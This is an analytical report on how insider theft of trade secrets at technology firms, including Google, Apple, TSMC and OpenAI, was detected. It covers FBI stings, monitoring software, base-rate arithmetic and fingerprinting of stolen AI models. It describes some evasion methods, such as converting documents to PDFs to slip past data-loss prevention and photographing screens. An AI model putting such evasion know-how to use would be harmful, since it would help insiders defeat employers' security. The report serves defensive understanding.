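Gregory Justice, a satellite engineer who worked night shifts in California, approached Russia on his own initiative. Court papers did not name his employer, but his father told reporters it was Boeing. According to ClearanceJobs (2016), Justice mailed a technical schematic to the naval attaché at the Russian embassy and followed up by phone. The Russians don't appear to have accepted his offer.

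The first warning sign the authorities have disclosed came in November 2015. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer who sold military secrets to phony Russian spy sentenced* (2017), a check of Justice's computer showed that he had inserted a USB device holding five folders of drawings and design information for a satellite programme. Investigators then found the addresses of the Russian embassy and consulate in his car. On 10 February 2016 he rang the attaché's office again, and two days later an undercover FBI agent contacted him, posing as a Russian intelligence officer.

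The computer check may not have triggered the investigation. Neither account explains who ordered it or why, and the FBI could have asked for it after learning of Justice's letter to the embassy. The agent's quick response to the second phone call suggests that the FBI was already monitoring him or the embassy. The public evidence does not show that USB checks would have worked without help from the FBI, although an employer that read about the case could reasonably conclude that its own checks would work.

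Justice met the agent five times and offered him "basically everything on our servers". He handed over thumb drives for $500 or $1,000 at a time, $3,500 in total. Code and Dagger's *How the FBI Foiled 'The Americans'-Style Plot to Steal Satellite Secrets* reports that his employer's software captured images of his screen about every six seconds, so the FBI could watch him copy the files. Most of the material was worth little, but experts told the FBI that some information on encryption and protection against jamming could have been damaging.

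Before the sting, investigators had evidence that Justice had copied files and tried to contact Russia. The sting proved that he would sell trade secrets to someone he believed was a Russian officer. Investigators could not recover the schematic he had already mailed to the Russians. He pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence.

A suspect's statements during a sting are weaker evidence than the material he hands over. Justice asked the agent for a powerful muscle relaxant, and prosecutors argued that he was planning to poison his wife. The judge found too little evidence of that and refused to impose the longer sentence they wanted. Justice loved spy films and enjoyed playing the spy. Ji's talk of joining the CIA deserves similar caution, since he had once lied to Xu about having an internship at Motorola.

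### Do stings produce the first lead?

In the cases of the GE engineer, Ji and Justice, the FBI had a named suspect before the deception began. The same was true of Elliott Doxer, an employee of the internet company Akamai, whose sting followed a foreign government's tip. These cases suggest that stings usually confirm and widen existing leads and seldom produce new ones.

A sting is likely to start from an earlier lead because an undercover officer has to know whom to contact. American defendants can also plead entrapment, arguing that the government induced them to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. Justice's letter to the embassy would have been strong evidence against that defence. If the FBI offered money to engineers at random, it would have no such evidence against those who accepted, and it would spend most of its time on people who had done nothing wrong.

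The argument is less convincing for double agents. A handler who trusts his recruit may mention others, as Kriuchkov did when he named companies his group had already targeted. Hull said the investigation into Xu led to further cases, though he could not say how many, and the seized phones may have started some of them. An intelligence service can also encourage a loyal employee to look recruitable and wait to see who approaches him. If that exposed a foreign officer, the service might choose to watch him instead of arresting him, and the case would never reach court.

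Court records are also a poor guide to how often stings fail. When a suspect refuses the money and reports the undercover officer, there is usually nothing to prosecute. The sting may have usefully cleared an innocent person, but it will not appear in a list of convictions.

### Why a company needs the government

GE's security officers questioned the engineer before the FBI did, and he lied to them. The FBI got further because it had evidence from a search warrant and could threaten him with prosecution, then offer him a way to avoid it. A company acting alone can threaten an employee with little more than dismissal, and it cannot lawfully read a handler's private email or have the handler arrested in Brussels.

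A company running a sting might break export law if it sent controlled technical data to someone it believed to be a foreign intelligence officer, even if its intentions were good. McKay wrote that Chinese intelligence typically concentrates on recruiting ethnic Chinese people, but an employer that chose whom to test on that basis would invite discrimination claims and treat loyal employees as suspects because of their ancestry.

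Stings can also damage trust. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails, and a fake recruitment approach that only tests whether people report it might be similarly acceptable. A sting goes much further, because someone befriends an employee, offers him money and encourages him to steal. Colleagues who found out might assume the next real approach was another test and ignore it. A canary file carries less of this risk because nobody has to tempt the employee into opening it.

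A company can still contribute a lot to a government operation. GE supplied convincing documents, a pretext for collecting the laptops, an estimate of the possible loss and witnesses for the trial, and it had to keep quiet. Hull said that many companies respond to an FBI warning about an employee by asking for the name, firing the person and thanking the agents, which ends the matter. This is understandable, because dismissal cuts off access immediately, while an investigation may take months and benefit other firms more than the one that waits.

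The risk a company takes by waiting to act against an insider depends on the kind of operation. GE could suspend its engineer on the first day because he was cooperating and could pretend to Xu that nothing had changed. Justice did not know he was under investigation, and cutting off his access would have warned him. He was still copying satellite files months after the USB check, and his employer had to trust that the FBI was his only buyer.

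## What have companies' own monitoring systems caught?

The FBI used software belonging to Gregory Justice's employer to watch him copy files. A technology company looking for insiders without government help would probably start with similar tools. They are good at documenting what a suspect did, but it is much harder to pick a suspect out of thousands of employees, because almost all of them are innocent.

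### How the software works

Data-loss prevention software runs on employees' computers and at the points where files leave the company's network. It logs emails with attachments, uploads, print jobs and copies to USB drives, with the user, time, file name and file size for each. Administrators write rules for what raises an alert, such as a file marked confidential, a passage that matches a protected document, or a transfer of more than 500 files to a private account. The software can then block the transfer, ask the employee to explain it, or let it go ahead and notify the security team.

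Behaviour analytics looks for changes in how someone works, so it can catch activity that nobody thought to write a rule for. The software collects log-ins, searches, downloads and door-badge records for a few weeks or months and calculates what is normal for each person. Suppose an engineer opens 20 design files on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily count varies) of 8. If she opens 60 one day, her count is (60 − 20) ÷ 8 = 5 standard deviations above her average, and a system set to alert at four would flag it. The software may also compare her with colleagues in the same job, because a deadline can double everyone's downloads at once.

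The software learns an employee's normal pattern from whatever they are doing at the time, so if they are already stealing files, the theft may look normal. An innocent change, such as moving to another team, may look suspicious.

A canary file is a decoy that raises an alarm when anyone tries to open or move it, so it works without a record of normal behavior. False alarms should be rare, although backup programs and curious employees will cause some. The main weakness is that the insider has to come across the file, and an engineer whose handler wants the design he works on every day may never do so. None of the court cases in this section is known to have begun with a canary file.

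An alert usually goes first to an analyst, who looks for an ordinary explanation such as a new project or a replacement laptop. If the analyst finds none, an investigator may talk to the employee's manager, the personnel department and the company's lawyers. These checks take time, so too many false alarms can exhaust the people who review them.

### Fifty innocent suspects

Suppose a foreign service has recruited two of a company's 5,000 employees. In a year, the company's monitoring system flags 80% of recruited employees and only 1% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 recruited employees and 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50 innocent ones, so about 3% of the employees it flags (1.6 ÷ 51.6) have been recruited.

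An alert multiplies the odds that an employee is guilty by 80, because guilty employees trigger it 80 times as often as innocent ones. But those odds started at about 1 to 2,500, so the alert raises them only to about 1 to 31.

A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent person who triggers one is no more likely than anyone else to trigger the other. The table shows the effect of investigating only people who trigger both.

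| Signals required | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first signal alone | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| A second, independent signal that is equally accurate | 1.28 | 0.5 | 72% |
| A second, independent but weaker signal, which flags 50% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent | 0.8 | 2.5 | 24% |
| A second signal that flags 80% of the guilty, but also 30% of the innocent people already flagged | 1.28 | 15 | 8% |

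The last row is probably the most realistic for two alerts from the same software. Someone moving to a new laptop may download many files and also copy them to a USB drive, so the second alert adds little evidence. A colleague's report or an FBI warning is more likely to be independent, because it comes from someone who has not seen the download logs.

Requiring two signals also lets more insiders go undetected. Of the two insiders, the first signal alone misses an average of 0.4, while requiring a second, equally accurate signal raises the average to 0.72. A company can reduce this problem by using the first alert only to decide whose activity to examine more closely, and waiting for a second before questioning anyone.

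These rates are invented, and a real company would struggle to measure its own. It can count the innocent people it has investigated, but to know what percentage of insiders its software catches, it would also need to know how many it has missed. If the company employs no insiders, all 50 suspects are innocent.

### Xiaoqing Zheng at GE Power

Zheng designed seals for steam turbines at GE Power in Schenectady, New York. China's Thousand Talents Program selected him in 2012. The program offers salaries and research funds to scientists who bring knowledge from abroad. He later started two turbine-parts businesses in China and sought money for them from local governments there. The public evidence does not show that an intelligence service approached him, so he is better described as a self-starting insider than a state-recruited one.

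*United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), the appeals court ruling that upheld Zheng's conviction, traces GE's investigation of him to a tip from the FBI. The FBI's Cincinnati office learned in November 2017, during an unrelated investigation, that Zheng had given a talk at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics that summer. The Albany office then passed the information to GE, which began looking into him. News reports gave a different order of events, which made the case look like a success for GE's monitoring. According to Power Magazine, the FBI opened its investigation after GE found a large number of encrypted files on Zheng's work computer in December 2017.

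The two accounts may both be partly right, because the Albany office could have opened its own formal case after GE reported the encrypted files. But the court's version rests on trial evidence, and in that version the FBI's lead was the trigger. Nardini does not name the unrelated investigation, but it was quite possibly the one into Xu Yanjun, since the same FBI office had questioned another GE engineer that month about a talk in Nanjing.

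Once GE had Zheng's name, its director of cyber security, Lucas Hilton, found more than 400 encrypted and renamed files on Zheng's computer. Hilton testified that he had never before seen a GE employee encrypt files on a work computer. Such encryption is much stronger evidence than a week of heavy downloading, because almost no innocent employees encrypt files at work.

In June 2018 GE secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he encrypted something. About three weeks later, on 5 July, it recorded him encrypting 40 files on the design and testing of seals. He hid them inside a picture of a sunrise and emailed it to his personal account under the subject line "nice view". The software did not block the transfer, and Zheng flew to China the next day. GE sent the recording to the FBI, whose agents searched his home and arrested him on 1 August, the day after he returned.

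He had already used the same method in June 2017 to send himself three files of turbine-blade drawings. Over the next few months, he sent more GE files to himself and to his nephew in China. Nothing in the court's account suggests that GE noticed any of these emails at the time. The FBI got its lead about five months after the June email, and GE first captured a transfer as it happened 13 months after that email.

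GE had an even earlier warning. *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?* (Behr, 2018) reports that Zheng copied 19,020 files to an external drive in 2014. He told company investigators that he had deleted them, and he kept his job. Two years later he disclosed one of his Chinese companies on a conflict-of-interest form. GE replied that it saw no immediate conflict but warned him not to use its proprietary information. The copying and the disclosure did not prove theft, but together they were a good reason to watch him more closely than the average engineer. If the 2014 copying was theft, at least three years passed before the FBI's lead.

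A jury convicted Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven, according to FindLaw's copy of the ruling in *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng*. He received 24 months in prison. Prosecutor Carla Freedman said in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the sentence that Zheng had wanted both to enrich himself and to benefit China.

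### Apple's log reviews

Apple's case against Xiaolang Zhang began when he resigned. Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's secret self-driving car project, which was open to about 5,000 of the company's employees. On 30 April 2018, after paternity leave and a trip to China, he told his supervisor he was resigning to be near his sick mother. Later in the meeting, he said he planned to join XMotors, a Chinese electric-car start-up. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in the security team, according to the criminal complaint by FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018).

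Apple cut off Zhang's access that day and began reviewing his logs the next. In one database of technical documents, he generated 3,390 log entries on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 to March 2018, an increase to roughly 300 times his earlier daily rate. In a second database, he generated 581 entries on 28 April alone, nearly as many as in all of the previous month.

The complaint describes Apple's review as a response to the resignation and mentions no alert from behaviour analytics, although almost any such system could have flagged a jump of that size, especially by someone on leave. The supervisor's suspicion therefore prompted the review, and the logs strongly corroborated it. Camera footage also showed Zhang entering the project's laboratories on the night of 28 April and leaving with a large box.

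Security staff used the footage when they questioned Zhang on 2 May. He first denied having been on the campus, then admitted it when they told him what they knew. He also admitted copying data to his wife's laptop and taking two circuit boards and a server. The laptop had a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's analysts considered about 60% of the data on the laptop "highly problematic". The engineer who visited Nanjing had only lied to GE's security officers, but Apple had evidence to confront Zhang with and got these admissions without the FBI.

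The lag was two days if the theft began with the downloads of 28 April. Zhang said he had taken the hardware before his leave started on 1 April, which would make the lag at least a month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) reported that agents arrested him at San Jose airport on 7 July, after he had bought a last-minute ticket to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). He was leaving for a private company, and the case did not establish that a state had recruited him.

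Apple's reviews that May also identified another engineer on the project, Weibao Wang, who had resigned in early April without saying where he was going. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) alleges that he opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company and that he had taken the project's entire source code in August 2016, five months after he joined. Wang flew to China on the night agents searched his home, and the charges against him remain unproven.

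If the allegations are true, Apple found him about 21 months after the first theft and only after he had left. The indictment does not explain why Apple was reading the logs in May 2018. Most likely, Zhang's resignation had made his supervisor suspicious and led Apple to check who else had been using the same databases. Agents searched both men's homes on 27 June, which supports this explanation.

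### Photographs at TSMC

The clearest example of a company's own monitoring leading to a case comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Prosecutors in Taiwan said TSMC noticed unusual patterns in a current employee's file access and then conducted its own investigation. TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

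The organiser, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chip-making equipment to TSMC. He wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometre production process, its most advanced at the time. Prosecutors described a supplier seeking business, not a foreign intelligence operation, so the case shows how company monitoring works but does not involve state recruitment.

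According to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), from August 2023 Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open confidential documents on their work laptops so that he could photograph them with his phone. No file left TSMC's network, so software that monitors only file transfers would not have detected this. But the log-ins left a record. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cited a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* that employees had repeatedly opened the 2-nanometre data from home for exactly three minutes at a time. That detail comes from a single newspaper report, but it fits the prosecutors' description.

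TechNode (2025) put the number of photographs at over 700, while a report in the *Liberty Times*, which TrendForce also summarised, put it at nearly a thousand. The lag from August 2023 to TSMC's report in July 2025 was just under two years. TSMC must have become suspicious somewhat before it made the report, but it has not said when.

Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, he borrowed the accounts and passwords of colleagues who did not know what he was doing. Behaviour analytics links activity to an account, so his searches would have appeared under his colleagues' names, and a reviewer who relied on the logs alone could have accused the wrong employee.

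In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million, which the company can avoid by paying TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron had earlier said it found no evidence that the technology had reached anyone else.

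### North Korean remote workers

Monitoring has caught state-placed workers much faster. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff in computer security, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a false identity. He passed the company's background checks, then spent his first 25 minutes on the job trying to put malicious software on his work computer, according to SecurityWeek's *KnowBe4 Hires Fake North Korean IT Worker, Catches New Employee Planting Malware*.

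KnowBe4's endpoint software, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack, raised an alert on 15 July. Security staff phoned the new employee to offer help, and his answers made them more suspicious. They then shared their data with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant, which helped confirm their findings. This account is KnowBe4's own, from *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, but a security training company has little reason to invent a story about its own failed hiring checks.

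A staffing agency supplied Amazon with a remote systems administrator who was supposedly in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. Keystrokes from a worker in the United States normally reach Amazon's servers within a few dozen milliseconds, but this worker's took about 110 milliseconds, according to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. The delay suggested that the person typing was controlling the laptop from much farther away.

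A slow connection could cause the same delay, so Amazon looked for a second signal before reaching a conclusion. It watched the worker for a few days and obtained the job application. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that the company would not have found this worker if it had not been looking for North Koreans in particular (Underhill, 2025, *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*).

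Monitoring software can detect state-placed workers more easily than state-recruited insiders because placed workers lie about who and where they are from the first day. The software can compare a worker's claimed location with the real one before he has stolen anything. A recruited insider like Ping Li has a real name, a real address and often many years of normal work. The detections at KnowBe4 and Amazon are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the same software would find such an insider.

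### When the suspect runs the inquiry

As general manager of Trenchant, Peter Williams could influence who came under suspicion. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the American government and its allies. Exploits are programs that use undisclosed software flaws to break into devices. Over three years from 2022, Williams sold at least eight exploits or parts of exploits to a Russian broker. The public accounts do not establish that a Russian service recruited him.

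When Trenchant learned that someone might have stolen or leaked its code, it had Williams directly oversee the investigation. The inquiry led the company to fire one of his subordinates, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the man took the blame. Williams kept stealing and selling exploits after he knew that the FBI was investigating.

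The dismissed researcher called himself a scapegoat. He said he worked on iPhone software and had no access to the Google Chrome exploits that the company suspected him of leaking, according to Lawfare. If that is true, an independent check of the access records would have strongly supported his account. Companies can use logs to clear innocent people as well as to find guilty ones, and with 50 false suspects for every one or two real ones, clearing people may be the more common use.

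Better software would not have solved the problem at Trenchant, because even a system that flagged 80% of guilty employees would be of little use if one of them received the alerts. Companies can reduce the risk by having someone outside the affected unit review the logs and by requiring a second person to approve closing an inquiry. This may be difficult for a small company, where often only the most senior technical people understand the evidence.

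Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he sold the tools for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, although Lawfare says he reportedly received $1.3 million. The United States also sanctioned the Russian broker, according to CyberScoop. None of these accounts shows what first led investigators to Williams, so the case can't be counted as a success for monitoring.

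Williams found out that a broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians. If he could recognise Trenchant's work on the open market, an honest colleague might also have recognised it and discovered the theft.

### AMSC's code in a Sinovel turbine

AMSC, an American company that made control software for wind turbines, discovered a theft, though its largest problem at first seemed to be an unpaid bill. Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer, owed it more than $800 million for goods and services delivered or promised.

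Two Sinovel employees had persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring AMSC's software with him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt on 7 March 2011. By the usual account, AMSC learned of the theft later that year, when engineers found its code running in a Sinovel turbine. That was less than ten months after the download, but by then Sinovel no longer needed to buy the software.

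Sinovel also copied the stolen software into turbines in Massachusetts, the U.S. Department of Justice reported when it announced that the company had been sentenced to the maximum fine. This put the code within easy reach of American investigators. A jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets, but the verdict does not show that Karabasevic was a state-recruited insider.

AMSC could identify its code because it knew exactly what it had written and had access to a machine running the code. To identify stolen model weights, an AI developer would need the same knowledge and access.

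### Could a developer recognise a stolen AI model?

Researchers are trying to meet the first condition with model fingerprints, features that identify a model and its descendants. To plant a fingerprint, a developer trains its model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, then asks those questions of any model it suspects. Other fingerprints are intrinsic, and the developer looks for them by comparing patterns already present in the models' weights. This comparison usually requires a copy of the suspect model, while the developer can check for some planted fingerprints just by sending the model questions.

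A fingerprint planted in a model can be far more reliable than an alert about an employee. Suppose a developer trains its model to answer ten secret questions in a particular way, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching any one answer. If the answers are independent, the chance that it matches all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Even if later changes to a stolen model have destroyed four of the answers, an unrelated model has only about a two in ten billion chance of matching six or more, so a developer could test thousands of models and expect no false matches.

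It is harder to tell how much of the fingerprint remains after a thief has changed the model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four common kinds of change. Fine-tuning trains the model further, quantisation stores its weights less precisely, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines it with other models. An ordinary company might make any of these changes to improve a model or make it cheaper to run, so a fingerprint has to survive them even if the thief has never heard of fingerprinting. The survey identifies fine-tuning as the main test of robustness, and reports that some researchers have designed methods specifically to erase planted fingerprints.

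Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, tested fingerprints on Meta's Llama 2 after four kinds of pruning. They removed 5% of the weights with two of the methods and 20% with the other two, because they had found that heavier pruning made the model noticeably worse. That limit is sensible, since few people would steal a model and then badly degrade it. HashChain, an existing fingerprint included for comparison, held up fairly consistently under all four. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the experiment provides little evidence about a much larger model that a well-funded laboratory has spent months retraining.

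*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), from the unfunded group Honest AGI, argues in its title that further training is not enough to disguise a stolen model. *KinGuard* (2026) proposes planting a fingerprint based on family relationships. This research is promising for the first condition, recognising the model, but helps much less with the second, getting access to it.

AMSC's engineers could reach the turbine because Sinovel was a customer. A company that stole a model and then sold access to it, or published its weights, would give the original developer a similar chance to examine it. But an intelligence service or military laboratory could run the model on a closed network, where no outsider could query it. Fingerprinting is therefore more useful against commercial thieves than against the states that a developer may fear most.

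Even a certain match would not identify the insider. The weights might have come from a hacked server, a cloud provider or a business partner with a legitimate copy. A developer could narrow this down by planting a different fingerprint in each copy it hands out internally. A match would then point to one team or server, and investigators could start with the people who had access to it instead of every employee, though only after the entire model had been stolen.

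## How were the insider cases at Google and OpenAI found?

Three American prosecutions, two involving Google and one involving OpenAI, show how these channels have worked at companies that build the most advanced AI models. No court has found that a foreign state recruited the insider in any of these cases, and none of the cases is known to involve model weights.

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented, because he went to trial and Google's security staff had to testify about what they saw and when. Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, reported that in August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a job recruiter in China. In April 2022 the recruiter passed on an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. Ding spoke with Yuan in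 May and began uploading Google's files the same month.

The dates below come from The Wire China's account of the trial and from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded the original charges.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads his first Google files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him the post of chief technology officer |
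| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China and meets investors for Rongshu |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the main series of uploads |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads 66 more files from China, and Google notices |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | An intern scans his badge at a Google entrance |
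| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him and closes the case |
| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 28–29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, cuts off his access and finds the old uploads |
| 5 January 2024 | Google refers the case to the FBI |
| 6 January 2024 | FBI agents search his home |

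### Why Google missed the uploads

Ding got around Google's data-loss prevention software by copying text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that this removed details the software relied on, such as a document's authors and the internal folder it came from. Without those details, a chip specification looked much like an employee's own notes. Ding's lawyers also described the files to the jury as his own notes.

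The volume of data made Ding harder to spot. Google's tool for tracking uploads and downloads recorded about six million events a day. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, so if each counted as one event, they made up about 0.002% of the daily total. Comparing these uploads with his earlier ones would have been more revealing, but the published testimony does not show whether Google's software did so.

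Zhisuan's application to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that ran the Beijing conference, needed professional references, and Ding named a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said he created a Gmail account in the man's name, used it to agree to a phone call, and downloaded a voice-changing program to his own work laptop the next day. The download alone would have been a weak warning sign, since people also use such programs for games.

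### The alert in December 2023

Google's monitoring did detect the upload on 2 December. Some of the 66 files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called him by video at 9 a.m. on 8 December, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark, that Ding was putting on his glasses as the call began, and that he did not seem to be in the office.

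Ding said he had kept the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that came from the company.

The alert did little to stop the theft, because more than 1,000 files from the earlier uploads were still in another personal account, and Fuller did not know about them. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must therefore have done so after signing the statement.

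A written promise was a reasonable response to suspected poaching, but Google's logs already contained evidence of something worse, Ding's earlier uploads. Investigators found them quickly once they searched his history at the end of the month. Google also compared where employees scanned their badges with where their accounts connected to the network. A mismatch was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the discrepancy when Ding's badge was in California and his laptop was in China. Google was also supposed to limit network access automatically for employees travelling to China, but Ding uploaded the 66 files from there.

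The intern who scanned the badge said Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office. If so, innocent mismatches between badge records and employees' locations may have been common, making them a less useful signal. But an employee working from home in San Jose should be easy to tell apart from one in Beijing.

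### The tip about Beijing

On the night of 28 December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation. Google suspended his network access an hour later. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and began deleting thousands of PDFs from his laptop. Google locked the laptop about half an hour later. The deletions could not hide much, because Google had logs of the uploads and the copies were still in his personal account.

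Reports differ on how Google discovered the theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it, as does the heading under which the indictment describes the 2 December alert. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* instead says Google first learned of Ding's double-dealing when it discovered the presentation.

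The testimony favours Law360's version. The alert started an inquiry into 66 files, which Fuller closed on 8 December. The tip, which came 19 months after the first upload, started the inquiry that uncovered the main theft. The public does not know who sent it. MiraclePlus had published a summary of the event the day after, naming Ding and describing his work at Google, so for more than a month anyone who read it could have made the connection. Google could have found the summary by searching Chinese start-up announcements for its own name.

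Ding's resignation might have exposed him even without the tip, because he had told an investigator only 18 days earlier that he was not leaving. Apple had begun reviewing Xiaolang Zhang's logs the day after Zhang resigned. The published accounts do not show that Google reviewed Ding's logs in the two days before the tip arrived.

The estimate of how much Ding had taken grew during the case. The US Department of Justice counted more than 500 files in its original indictment and more than 1,000 in the later one. By the end, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading them. The files had certainly left Google's control, but it is much less clear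 that a competitor gained anything from them.

### Was Ding working for China?

In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of them for economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts, leaving only the trade-secret convictions.

The main problem was that Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023, when he was looking for customers and partners. Prosecutors argued that he could have had the plan from the start. Judge Chhabria told them at a hearing that it was a "real stretch" to infer his intentions in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors also pointed to Ding's download of the files in December 2023, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented it to the jury as a theft.

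In his ruling, Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that Ding had at most later developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026), and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

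On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, although The Next Web notes that the standard is demanding.

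Even the jury's original verdict did not mean that a state had recruited Ding, because economic espionage does not require state sponsorship, as Chhabria had held in an earlier ruling reported by Courthouse News. The people known to have courted Ding were a job recruiter and the chairman of a private start-up. He is best described as an insider who acted on his own initiative, hoped to build a business in China and would have welcomed the state as a customer.

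The American government still treats the case as a serious foreign theft. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so sanctioning these entities does not amount to a finding that Beijing directed Ding.

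Google's failure to notice the uploads is relevant regardless of who stood to benefit, because a state-recruited insider could copy files in the same way. The tip is a less useful precedent, because a competent handler would have told Ding not to advertise Google's technology on stage in Beijing.

### The engineers accused of taking files to Iran

In February 2026 prosecutors accused three Silicon Valley engineers, two of them former Google employees, of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and taking some of the material to Iran. They charged the engineers with theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice but not economic espionage, and the charges do not establish that Iran recruited anyone.

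According to the indictment, one of the engineers moved hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging service. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders.

Prosecutors say the copying continued over the following months, when she and her husband, who worked at another technology company, photographed screens showing confidential material. She allegedly photographed his work computer the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023. Google could block her access to its network, but it could not monitor a private phone photographing another company's screen. The TSMC engineers had also relied on photographs, but they were detected through their log-ins.

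If the allegations are true, Google accepted a false signed statement twice in about four months, from this engineer in August and from Ding in December. Such a statement can help prosecutors, because lying in it suggests the person knew the copying was wrong. But it does little to protect the files, since someone willing to steal them will probably also sign a false statement.

### The recorder at OpenAI

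On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the device had been there since about 28 September. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting it. He has pleaded not guilty, and the accusations remain unproven.

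Public accounts of the criminal complaint do not explain why anyone looked behind the television. Someone may have been doing a routine search for listening devices or repairing the screen. A radio scan may also have detected the recorder. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that prompts about building it included a request for "live listening", which suggests that it could transmit. Knowing how it was found would help other developers, because they can schedule searches and scans but can't rely on a repair to expose a device by chance.

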